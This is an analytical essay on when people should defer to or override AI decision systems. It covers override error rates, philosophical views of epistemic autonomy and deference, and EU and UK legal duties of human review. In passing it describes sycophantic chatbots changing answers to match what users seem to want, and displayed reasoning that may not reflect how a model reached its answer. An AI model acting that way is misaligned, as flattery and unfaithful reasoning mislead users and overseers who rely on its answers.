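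It can be hard to establish that an AI is more reliable than the person using it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had surpassed clinicians, which found that only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim. Some gave clinicians only the information that the software received, which leaves out much of what a doctor would normally know. The studies tested an earlier generation of diagnostic software, and better evidence now exists for some tasks. The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, gives hospitals good reason to use such software, but it did not test whether a radiologist should accept the software's verdict when she disagrees.

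### When overriding the AI helps

Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions and gives the wrong answer at rate e. A person reviews every decision. She catches and reverses a share h of the wrong answers, but also mistakenly reverses a share f of the correct ones. Per case, she repairs h × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). Her overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

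If an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of those errors fixes 40. If she also reverses 5% of the 900 correct answers, she adds 45 errors, and the total rises to 105. She is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one, but she would need to be nine times as likely to break even.

The more accurate the AI is, the more discriminating she must be:

| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Highest f that breaks even if she catches 40% of errors | How many times likelier she must be to reverse a wrong answer than a correct one |
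|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 10% | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 4.4% | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 2.1% | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.4% | 99 |

If an AI had an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who still reversed 5% of its correct answers would correct 4 errors and add about 50 in every 1,000 cases. She might still think her reviews helped, especially if nobody told her about the errors she added. The probation officers in the studies Huq cites may have been in this position. Only experiments can show how often real reviewers correct errors and how often they reverse correct answers.

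The rule treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with a 10% error rate, suppose the errors she repairs are missed cancers and the ones she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans. Her overrides then do more good than harm if a missed cancer is more than 1.125 times as bad as an unnecessary scan (45 divided by 40), which it surely is. At a 1% error rate, with the same 5% rate of mistaken reversals, a missed cancer would have to be more than 12 times as bad. That may still be true, but judging it requires an estimate of how much harm the extra scans do.

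The rule also uses averages, which can hide a useful kind of override. Suppose the reviewer in the first example based 30 of her 85 overrides on facts that were not in the AI's input, such as a prisoner's proof that the police had arrested the wrong man, and 27 of these were right. She made the other 55 on a hunch, and only 13 were right. Without the hunches, she would correct 27 of the AI's 100 errors and add 3, leaving 76 errors instead of 105. So even someone who cares only about accuracy should ask which grounds for overriding have a good record, rather than forbid overriding altogether.

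The AI's error rate may also vary between groups of cases. If it errs in 10% of all cases but in 30% of those involving a rare condition, a reviewer who can recognise the condition can improve accuracy in those cases by being only a little over twice as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one.

Finally, the rule assumes that anyone who overrides a wrong answer will choose the right one. That is true for a yes-or-no decision, but a radiologist choosing among several categories may replace one wrong category with another. Overriding then helps less often than the rule implies.

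### Lange's objections to preemption

Lange first objects that an authority may lack evidence that the user has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher J. M. Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated carefully that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, gave him a different route and flew off without explaining. Bocheński followed, though he had no sign that the instructor had considered his reasons. Lange thinks that people will assume even more readily that an AI with an impressive record has considered theirs. Grundmann's version of preemption already exempts evidence that the expert lacks, so the objection succeeds only against stricter versions. Still, the exemption does not help someone who wrongly assumes that the AI has taken everything into account.

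Lange's next objection builds on Lackey's point that people in irrational communities choose irrational authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and preemption would then require him to set his doubts aside. Lange expects AI to make such errors harder to escape, because it can shape what people see and does not show the hesitation or inconsistency that might expose a bad human adviser.

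Jäger has a partial reply to Lackey. If an authority must actually be in a better position to know, the supremacist leader was never an authority, and the follower's mistake was to choose him. The same goes for an unreliable AI. Weighing all the evidence would not obviously have helped the follower either, if all his evidence came from the same community. Lange's remark about hesitation fits image classifiers better than chatbots that display a chain of reasoning, including doubts and corrections. However, Lack and colleagues point out that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so users cannot rely on it to recognize an unreliable answer.

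Lange also objects that a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict will not understand why the verdict is true. This matters if understanding is valuable in itself, but someone who cares only about accuracy could accept the loss.

Another objection, which Jäger takes from Katherine Dormandy, is that preemption discards evidence. Suppose the radiologist and the software both conclude that a scan shows cancer. If her reasons are at least partly independent of the software's, she should be more confident than she would be based on the software's result alone. Under preemption, she would set those reasons aside, so they could not add to her confidence.

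### The total-evidence alternative

Lange proposes that the AI's output should be a strong reason that the user combines with her own. Strong deference remains the default, but she should withhold or reconsider it in any of four situations:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the field for which someone has validated the system.
- Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
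- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Somebody has to notice when one of the four conditions holds, and this gives people a role even if no one has a moral claim to a human decision. Lange regards this as a purely epistemic case for human control.

The conditions can be hard to apply. A radiologist can easily spot a domain mismatch if the software's manual excludes patients with implants. A mismatch is much harder to spot when an image falls within the official limits but differs subtly from the training data. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a lease or a rash may have no validated domain to check against.

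It is hard for one person to notice that an AI system is unreliable. Suppose a system is expected to err on 1% of scans of very dense breasts, and a radiologist reads 100 of them. A system with that error rate will still make two or more errors about a quarter of the time, and one with twice that rate will make one or none about 40% of the time. So even if she eventually learned the truth about every scan, she could hardly tell the two systems apart from her own experience, though a hospital that pooled thousands of results could. Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner can check each prediction against the clock and soon learns how far to trust it. Chatbot users seldom make such checks. Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people shown one of Google's AI summaries click through to the source to verify it.

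The conflicting authority condition becomes less useful as AI improves. If no human is comparably reliable, only another AI can trigger it, and two systems trained on similar data may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Novel evidence is the easiest condition to apply when the AI has a short list of known inputs. The radiologist knows that the mammography software did not analyse the tomosynthesis slices, and a board member can find out whether the parole tool uses prison conduct reports. A chatbot user can add the missing fact and ask again, as Lange suggests. But a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer because the user seems to want a different one, even if the new fact should make no difference.

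Lange concludes that few current systems fully qualify for this kind of deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough, because Lange also requires continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to tell when the conditions apply. In practice, hospitals and developers would have to provide most of this.

### How much default deference differs from preemption

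Lange's four conditions closely resemble the limits Grundmann puts on preemption. Grundmann also lets people use evidence the expert lacks, reject a claim that most other experts reject, and ignore an expert who strays outside their field. A defender of preemption can respond to signs of unreliability by saying that an unreliable system was never an authority or is no longer one.

Lange's view and preemption might differ in the earlier case of the radiologist who sees spiky edges on a lung nodule that the software has classified as benign. Suppose the software analysed the same image and has an excellent record on such nodules, and she has no other evidence. None of Lange's conditions applies, so she should defer under his rule, as she should under preemption. But Lange also says she should combine the output with her own reasons, which include the spiky edges, and he does not say how much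 weight to give them. Combining them makes little practical difference unless the edges can sometimes change her decision. She would then need a rule for when they should, and Grundmann would object that she is counting evidence the software has already used.

She can resolve this by accounting for her uncertainty about the software. Suppose it estimates a 2% risk of cancer, while her own reading suggests 60%. She is 95% sure that the software is the better judge of this nodule, and would otherwise trust herself. A weighted average gives a risk of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. If she orders a follow-up scan for any risk above 3%, she should order one here, although she would not if she deferred fully to the software. Grundmann similarly concedes that weak evidence of someone's expertise only partly displaces a person's own reasons. If she were 99% sure of the software, the average would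 be about 2.6% and she would not order the scan. Her decision therefore depends less on which theory of deference she accepts than on how good the evidence is that the software judges nodules like this one better than she does.

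## The view that independent reasoning is worth protecting for its own sake

Some philosophers think that reasoning for oneself has a value that does not depend on getting more answers right. If an AI were always right and everybody knew it, a radiologist would have no reason to give her own reading any weight, and a parole board could only add errors by making its own predictions. These philosophers would still think that people lost something by taking all their answers from the AI.

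Kant's *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) gave this view its motto, "Have courage to use your own reason!" Kant used "tutelage" to mean people's inability to use their understanding without someone else's direction, and he blamed them for it if they lacked courage rather than intelligence. He mocked the convenience of relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for diet. He also thought that people's guardians exaggerate the danger of thinking alone, because people would learn to do it after a few mistakes. People who relied on a perfect AI would avoid those mistakes, so a follower of Kant has to explain why they should learn to think alone at all.

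### Why nobody can reason entirely alone

Kant's motto would be bad advice if it meant that people should believe only what they have checked themselves. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, Zagzebski (2013) calls that position extreme epistemic egoism. An extreme egoist never treats another person's belief as a reason to share it. She accepts a chemist's conclusion only if the chemist can demonstrate it to her from what she already knows.

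Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why she would end up knowing very little. He believes smoking causes lung cancer and relativity physics is correct, but he has not done the research behind either belief and suspects he lacks the mathematical ability ever to follow the evidence for relativity. He could study enough to become independent of some experts, but if he tried to do without all of them, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Asking other doctors whether a cardiologist is good would not restore his independence either, because he would then be relying on those doctors. Hardwig concludes it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

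Zagzebski adds that extreme egoism undermines itself. The egoist trusts her own perception and reasoning, and by using them she discovers that many other people are reliable. If she still refuses to believe anyone, she must care more about her own faculties than about the truth. A weak egoist feels obliged to take other people's beliefs into account only when she has evidence that those people are reliable. Zagzebski thinks even this is incoherent. Each of us has to trust our own faculties without independent proof that they work, and other people plainly have the same faculties, so consistency requires us to give them the same basic trust. That argument does not extend easily to a chatbot, which does not share human perception or memory. Someone may reasonably trust a stranger's directions without asking about his record, but still want to see a chatbot's record before trusting its answers.

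### Autonomy in degrees

Bracker and van Woudenberg also begin with Kant and reject both extreme and weak egoism. Their account of epistemic autonomy includes the features described earlier (working things out, well-founded trust and using one's own competences) and adds believing conscientiously. They hold that a person can have more or less of each feature.

Suppose a pharmacist, a patient and a pharmacy student ask the same chatbot whether it is safe to drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The chatbot correctly advises against it. The juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down the drug, so too much of the drug reaches the blood.

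The pharmacist knows how the enzyme works and checks that the explanation makes sense. Her autonomy is high on every feature, even if she had forgotten about grapefruit until the chatbot mentioned it. The patient cannot judge the chemistry, but he knows that his hospital has tested the chatbot on drug questions, and he checks that the answer is about his drug and not a similar one. He works out very little for himself, but he is conscientious and has good reason to trust the chatbot.

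The student pastes the answer into an assignment without ever having wondered whether the chatbot is reliable. Unlike the patient, she could have worked out the answer herself, using last week's lecture, but she bypasses that competence. If her good marks then convince her that she understands drug interactions, this is what Bracker and van Woudenberg call "autonomy self-deception", an illusion of competence that accompanies real dependency.

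The graded account explains why the student seems worse off than the patient, although both took the chatbot's word and now have a true belief. But it gives no way to weigh the features against each other. Someone could also accept it as a description of autonomy and still ask why more autonomy is better.

### Understanding and true belief

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) discusses why a novice should ever think through a question that an expert has already answered. He imagines an amateur baker who wants a fancy dessert when Martha Stewart is there and happy to make it. If only the dessert matters, the amateur should let her make it.

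Matheson answers that thinking can produce understanding, which deference cannot. In his example, Dana, a logic student, takes her professor's word that a certain rule never leads from a true statement to a false one. Her belief is already justified and true, and even counts as knowledge. After more thought, she holds the same belief but now sees for herself why the rule works.

A perfect AI could give Dana the proof and might be an excellent tutor, but she would still have to follow the proof herself. The argument therefore counts only against what Matheson calls mere deference, which is taking an answer on someone's word without considering the reasons. Dana can accept the answer and then work out why it is true. Even a defender of preemption can study the reasons for a verdict to understand it.

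Matheson also thinks that people who know the reasons for a belief can respond better to new evidence. For example, Bill believes butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then hears that a group of nutrition studies was seriously flawed, but he does not know whether his source relied on them, so he cannot tell whether to change his mind. A perfect AI would remove this problem, because Bill could ask it again. Today's AI is not perfect, so he has a practical reason to learn what the evidence is.

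Understanding would still be valuable if AI were perfect, but more so for some subjects than others. Few people need to understand how chemists establish the formula of caffeine, another of Matheson's examples, and most would make mistakes if they tried to work it out. The pharmacy student has a much better reason to understand how drugs interact, because she has chosen to master that subject.

In *Autonomous knowledge*, Tweedt reviews a book in which J. Adam Carter makes a stronger claim, that even knowledge requires autonomy. A person must come to a belief herself, not because an external device compelled her to hold it. On this view, a brain implant that forced true beliefs on someone might give her no knowledge. This probably doesn't count against ordinary deference, because someone who chooses to ask a chatbot and believes the answer was not compelled to believe it.

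### Intellectual virtue

Duncan Pritchard defends independent reasoning as a part of good intellectual character, which includes virtues such as curiosity, humility and perseverance. In an interview with Aaron James, he says that technology makes people smarter when they use their higher-level abilities to direct the offloading of lower-level ones. For example, a historian may let a database search the archives while she decides what to look for and whether the results make sense. Pritchard argues that she cannot offload the virtues too, because she needs them to direct the offloading. He worries that AI removes the need for the activities that develop these virtues. A student who has an AI write her essay skips the reading, reasoning and arguing that would have improved her mind. Pritchard's paper "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will" is about AI agents,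 which carry out whole tasks by themselves.

In *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance*, Turner (2022) similarly worries that future brain-computer interfaces might make people less disposed to keep going when a problem is hard. Matheson thinks even failed attempts can build character. His example is Carl, who reads the research on climate change but cannot follow the statistics. Carl still believes the climate scientists, but he now understands the debate better and has learned something about his own limits.

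Pritchard's argument combines a claim about what virtues are with a prediction about what will happen to them. The claim is plausible, since nobody can be curious on someone else's behalf, but the prediction needs evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that students have retained less mathematics since chatbots became available, but this does not by itself show that their character has suffered. People might also exercise their virtues elsewhere, as chess players do when they struggle over positions that a computer could analyse in seconds.

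If the AI were perfect, curiosity and perseverance would also be much less useful for finding the truth. Matheson holds that good intellectual character would still be valuable in itself. Many people admire someone who wants to see how things work even when she could look up the answer, but this argument has little force for anyone who does not share that admiration.

### Moral deference

Suppose a woman stops eating meat only because a perfect AI has told her that eating it is wrong, and she has no idea why it is wrong. Most people would find this stranger than giving up grapefruit juice because the same AI told her to.

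The philosopher Alison Hills, whom Matheson quotes, offers one explanation. To understand why an action is wrong, a person has to appreciate the reasons that make it wrong, not merely know what they are. If the AI adds that animals suffer on farms, the woman can repeat this without seeing why their suffering should matter to her. She may then have to ask the AI again about leather shoes. She may also lack the right motive. Someone who visits a lonely friend because a chatbot told her to has done the right thing, but the friend might reasonably wish she had come because he was lonely.

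Zagzebski (2012) applies her principles of authority to moral questions as well, and moral deference sometimes seems right. A man who knows he is selfish might do well to let a fairer friend tell him how to divide an inheritance with his sister. If he insisted on understanding the answer before acting on it, his sister would suffer for it. So the awkwardness of moral deference suggests that people still have something to learn after taking correct moral advice, not that they should reject it.

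Hospitals can check a mammography system's verdicts against biopsy results, but there is no agreed test for moral verdicts. That is a strong reason to be wary of moral advice from real AI systems, although it would not apply to an AI that everyone knew to be perfect.

### A public that reasons separately

Kant thought that few individuals would learn to think for themselves unaided, but that the public almost certainly would if people were free to argue in print, because a few independent thinkers would spread the habit. In his view, an army officer has to obey orders but must be free to publish criticisms of them. A benefits official could likewise follow an AI's verdicts at work and criticise them in public, but only if she can still form a view of her own.

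Reasoning separately can also make a group more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone instead copies an AI that is right 95% of the time, the majority will be right 95% of the time, so the group becomes slightly less accurate even though each person becomes far more accurate. Real people's errors are seldom independent because many people read the same news, so the advantage of reasoning separately is smaller in practice and may disappear. It would not exist if the AI were perfect. This argument therefore supports independent reasoning as a safeguard against error rather than for its own sake.

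*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* makes a related case about the people citizens rely on for trustworthy information. It opposes centralised schemes that treat AI as superior to these human intermediaries, and favours letting the intermediaries contest each other's claims.

Matheson doubts that a novice's thinking does much for society. If climate scientists agree, one more amateur looking into the question will hardly improve anyone else's position. But it could matter if all amateurs stopped looking into such questions, just as it would matter if everyone stopped voting, even though one vote rarely decides an election. Matheson does accept, following Bertrand Russell, that a community benefits indirectly when its members become better thinkers.

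### The extended-mind reply

Critics can say that this approach draws the boundary of a person's thinking in the wrong place. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers discuss players of the game Tetris, who have to fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players therefore rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking if it happened entirely in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

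Clark and Chalmers make the same argument about beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes the address of a museum in the notebook he always carries. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that both believe the museum is on 53rd Street, even before Otto opens his notebook. If they are right, someone who multiplies on paper or discovers her opinions by writing them down is thinking with these tools, and it would be odd to regret that the work is no longer done in her head. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026), Carter and Neil Levy similarly argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

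A chatbot fits this model only partly. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can easily find what he needs, automatically endorses what he reads, and wrote it down because he had consciously endorsed it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about everything and believes every reply. She meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because she has never considered the answers before. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary. If it is not, her automatic acceptance, which Shaw and Nave would call cognitive surrender, helps make the chatbot part of her mind.

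But a process can be part of someone's mind without being under her control. The effects of brainwashing are inside a person's head, but few would call the resulting beliefs autonomous. So even if the extended-mind view is correct, the pharmacy student could still lack autonomy. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education* (2026) accepts that AI will become part of students' thinking and treats this as a reason for more concern. If using AI feels as natural as remembering, students will be less inclined to develop their own memory and reasoning.

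### Whether generative AI is different in kind

A calculator carries out a step that its user has chosen, and Otto's notebook never suggests where he should go. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that generative AI can also explain, combine evidence, evaluate options and recommend one. It can even influence what a person is trying to do. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person directs from within and what she does with an ordinary tool. For instance, a novelist may accept a suggested sentence and then plan the rest of the chapter around it.

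Offloading a calculation is conceptually different from surrendering the judgement of what it means. If a person hands over both, no experiment could show that she made the judgement herself. But people could hand over their judgement long before AI, as Kant's remark about the pastor shows, and a client who signs whatever her lawyer gives her does so today. People can also use a chatbot without handing over their judgement. Gutoreva and colleagues, who want people to treat AI as part of the self, therefore see the danger in unstructured delegation, where nobody has decided which parts of the thinking the person will keep doing.

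A chatbot is cheaper and faster than a pastor or a lawyer, and it answers questions on almost any subject. Only evidence can show whether this leads people to rely on its judgement instead of their own more often, and whether they later find it hard to go back to judging for themselves. If heavy users kept all their abilities, Pritchard's prediction would be wrong, but the pharmacy student would still not understand why the juice is dangerous.

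## Legal duties of human review and the view that institutions must carry the check

A pharmacy student who copies a chatbot's answer mostly harms her own education, but an official who copies a system's answer about a prisoner or a benefit claimant can harm someone else. European and British law therefore require, or at least encourage, a person to take part in such decisions. Some critics think the law relies too heavily on that person. They want the institution that chooses the system to prove that its staff can use it safely, and to take responsibility for the harm if they can't.

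### The right not to face a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a benefit or a loan. An organisation may not base such a decision solely on automated processing unless a law authorises this, a contract with the person makes it necessary, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to review the decision.

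The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A lender could pay someone to click "confirm" under every automatic refusal and then say that a person had decided. European regulators tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the draft's statement that "the controller" (the organisation responsible for the processing) "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement." Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, repeats the guidelines' conditions in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

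Two companies could also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because each lender decided independently whom to accept. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. If SCHUFA had won, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, because SCHUFA could have said that only the lender decided, and the lender could have said that the clerk who signed the refusal made the decision.

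Under the ruling, actual practice matters more than formal powers. If a clerk is free to ignore the score but refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, the score may count as the decision. But "draws strongly" is a vague standard, and the case concerned credit. A parole board that nearly always followed a private company's risk rating would raise a similar question, but a separate EU directive governs criminal justice.

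The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, wrote in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the proposal would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that national governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The law firm NautaDutilh notes in *The Digital Omnibus* that the existing rules stay in force until the EU institutions settle a final text.

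### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies even where a person clearly makes the final decision. It classes AI systems as high-risk in areas such as hiring, credit, education and law enforcement, and regulates how companies design them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

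Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. A radiologist could know about automation bias and still follow a wrong marker. Most of the rule concerns what overseers are able to do, and a provider could comply fully even if the overseers caught hardly any errors.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, it can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

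These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

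Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new rules generally allow organisations to make significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits when the decisions use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must give the people affected information about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

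A decision falls under these rules if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The statute does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, proposes five criteria in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
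- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision, so spot checks or having designed the system are not enough. In its example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful. But if software predicts how productive a factory worker will be and sets the pay for each shift without any review, the decision is solely automated.

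The criteria match several of the conditions for usable authority described earlier, but they don't include having enough time or being free to disagree without penalty. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was published as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026 and was still a draft in June.

The American privacy organisation EPIC objects that the draft covers only an extremely narrow set of decisions. An employer that shows meaningful human involvement escapes the special rules for automated decisions, so it has an incentive to describe a hurried review as a real one. The regulator has already seen some of the resulting confusion, and its draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently.

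### The presumption of automation

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further than the legal tests. It rejects several common assumptions about human oversight, including that a decision can't be automated if a person supervises the system. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It therefore advises organisations whose operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were acting on its own and to put effective oversight in place. The EDPS describes this as practical advice, not legal interpretation.

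To apply the presumption, an organisation has to find out how heavily its staff rely on the system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This might be rubber-stamping, but officers should agree with an accurate tool most of the time. Suppose a yes-or-no tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and two officers each override it 50 times, so both follow it in 95% of cases. One officer reverses the 50 wrong answers, so no errors remain. The other picks cases at random, corrects two or three errors and adds about 47, so about 95 remain.

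In May 2026, the EDPS followed its analysis with a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It suggests planting artificial anomalies in operators' work, where this would not affect anyone, and recording how quickly and accurately the operators respond. Unlike counting overrides, such tests could distinguish between the two officers. They would need to include correct outputs too, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

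Much of the checklist concerns the employer. Job descriptions should state that operators may override the system, and operators should be able to halt it entirely, "without risk of reprisal", if they suspect a wider fault. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. At least two people should independently oversee decisions with legal effects, and someone must be responsible for settling their disagreements. The checklist also recommends regularly testing how operators decide without the system's help. An institution can't use the checklist to prove legal compliance, and the EDPS warns that human oversight does not make up for bad design. If a system needs frequent correction to avoid harm, the institution should not put it into use until it has fixed the problem.

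### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the whole approach of requiring human oversight is mistaken. Green sorted 41 policies on human oversight, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents, by what they demand. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including all ten about American risk-assessment tools, emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input.

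Green thinks none of these demands works. Restricting solely automated decisions has little effect because a person already makes the final decision in most of the controversial cases, such as sentencing and child welfare. The right to request human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the resources to pursue it, and by then the decision may have harmed them.

Green argues that discretion is no better, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. American judges often departed from risk assessments, but typically to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. In some studies, they also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green says the vast majority of the research supports this conclusion, but mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many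 of the errors made by a tool that helps decide which families to investigate.

Policies that ask for meaningful oversight do not define it exactly, but Green finds three requirements in them. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it, and must consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. Judges already meet the first requirement. On the second, Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The third is hard to meet because people tend to give extra weight to whatever the algorithm highlights, often without noticing. In experiments, seeing a risk score made judges and others weigh risk more heavily relative to other considerations.

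Green accepts that better training and software are likely to improve these results somewhat. But agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks that judging such a prediction is harder than making one's own. This is too strong as a general claim, since a reviewer may know a fact that the algorithm lacks, but it is convincing where she has only the information that the algorithm used.

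Green's other main criticism is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, and about whether relying on it would violate the defendant's right to due process. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. Requiring discretion let the court avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to influence sentences.

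The court could answer that evidence can be useful without being decisive. A judge may order three reports before sentencing and find that any two would have led her to the same sentence. That removes the contradiction, but the court would still have had to ask whether COMPAS was reliable enough to be one of the reports.

Oversight policies also shift blame onto the people who use the system. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said that the technology had not failed. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the department's leaders and the companies more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use the system. This is another example of the moral crumple zone,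 and Green adds that a legal duty of human oversight can help create one.

### Justification by the agency and approval by the public

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and then get the public's approval before using it for high-stakes decisions. Green does not want agencies to remove the human reviewer and let algorithms run unchecked, or to stop using algorithms altogether.

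The agency would first ask whether the use is one that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green gives police face recognition as an example, and thinks that greater accuracy or better oversight could even make such surveillance worse. For other uses, the agency would consider how far independent tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair, and how much the decision calls for individual discretion. Green combines the answers like this:

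| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm assisting where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm assisting where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also have to show that the combination improves decisions. Everyone should assume that the human oversight does not work until someone shows that it does. Developers would test the combination first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with officials making simulated decisions. After adopting the system, the agency would keep records of overrides and check them for problems such as racial disparities.

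The public, or a body answerable to it, would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. American federal agencies could use their existing procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final rule responds to them.

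The proposal gives the job of checking to those with the most power over the system. A parole board member can't choose the software or set her caseload, and she sees too few cases to estimate the software's error rate. Her agency can do all three. If the law required agencies to publish evidence first, they would also find it harder to blame her for an error that their own tests had shown she would probably miss.

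Those who favour deferring to more reliable AI will object that the burden of proof falls only on the algorithm. In the table, people keep making decisions unless the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but nobody has to prove that the existing officials decide well. If a tool would prevent 100 wrong detentions a year, delaying it for a two-year review would allow 200 such detentions. Green points out that an agency that refuses an algorithm can still reform in other ways. But it may also do nothing, so the review should compare the tool with the decisions officials make now.

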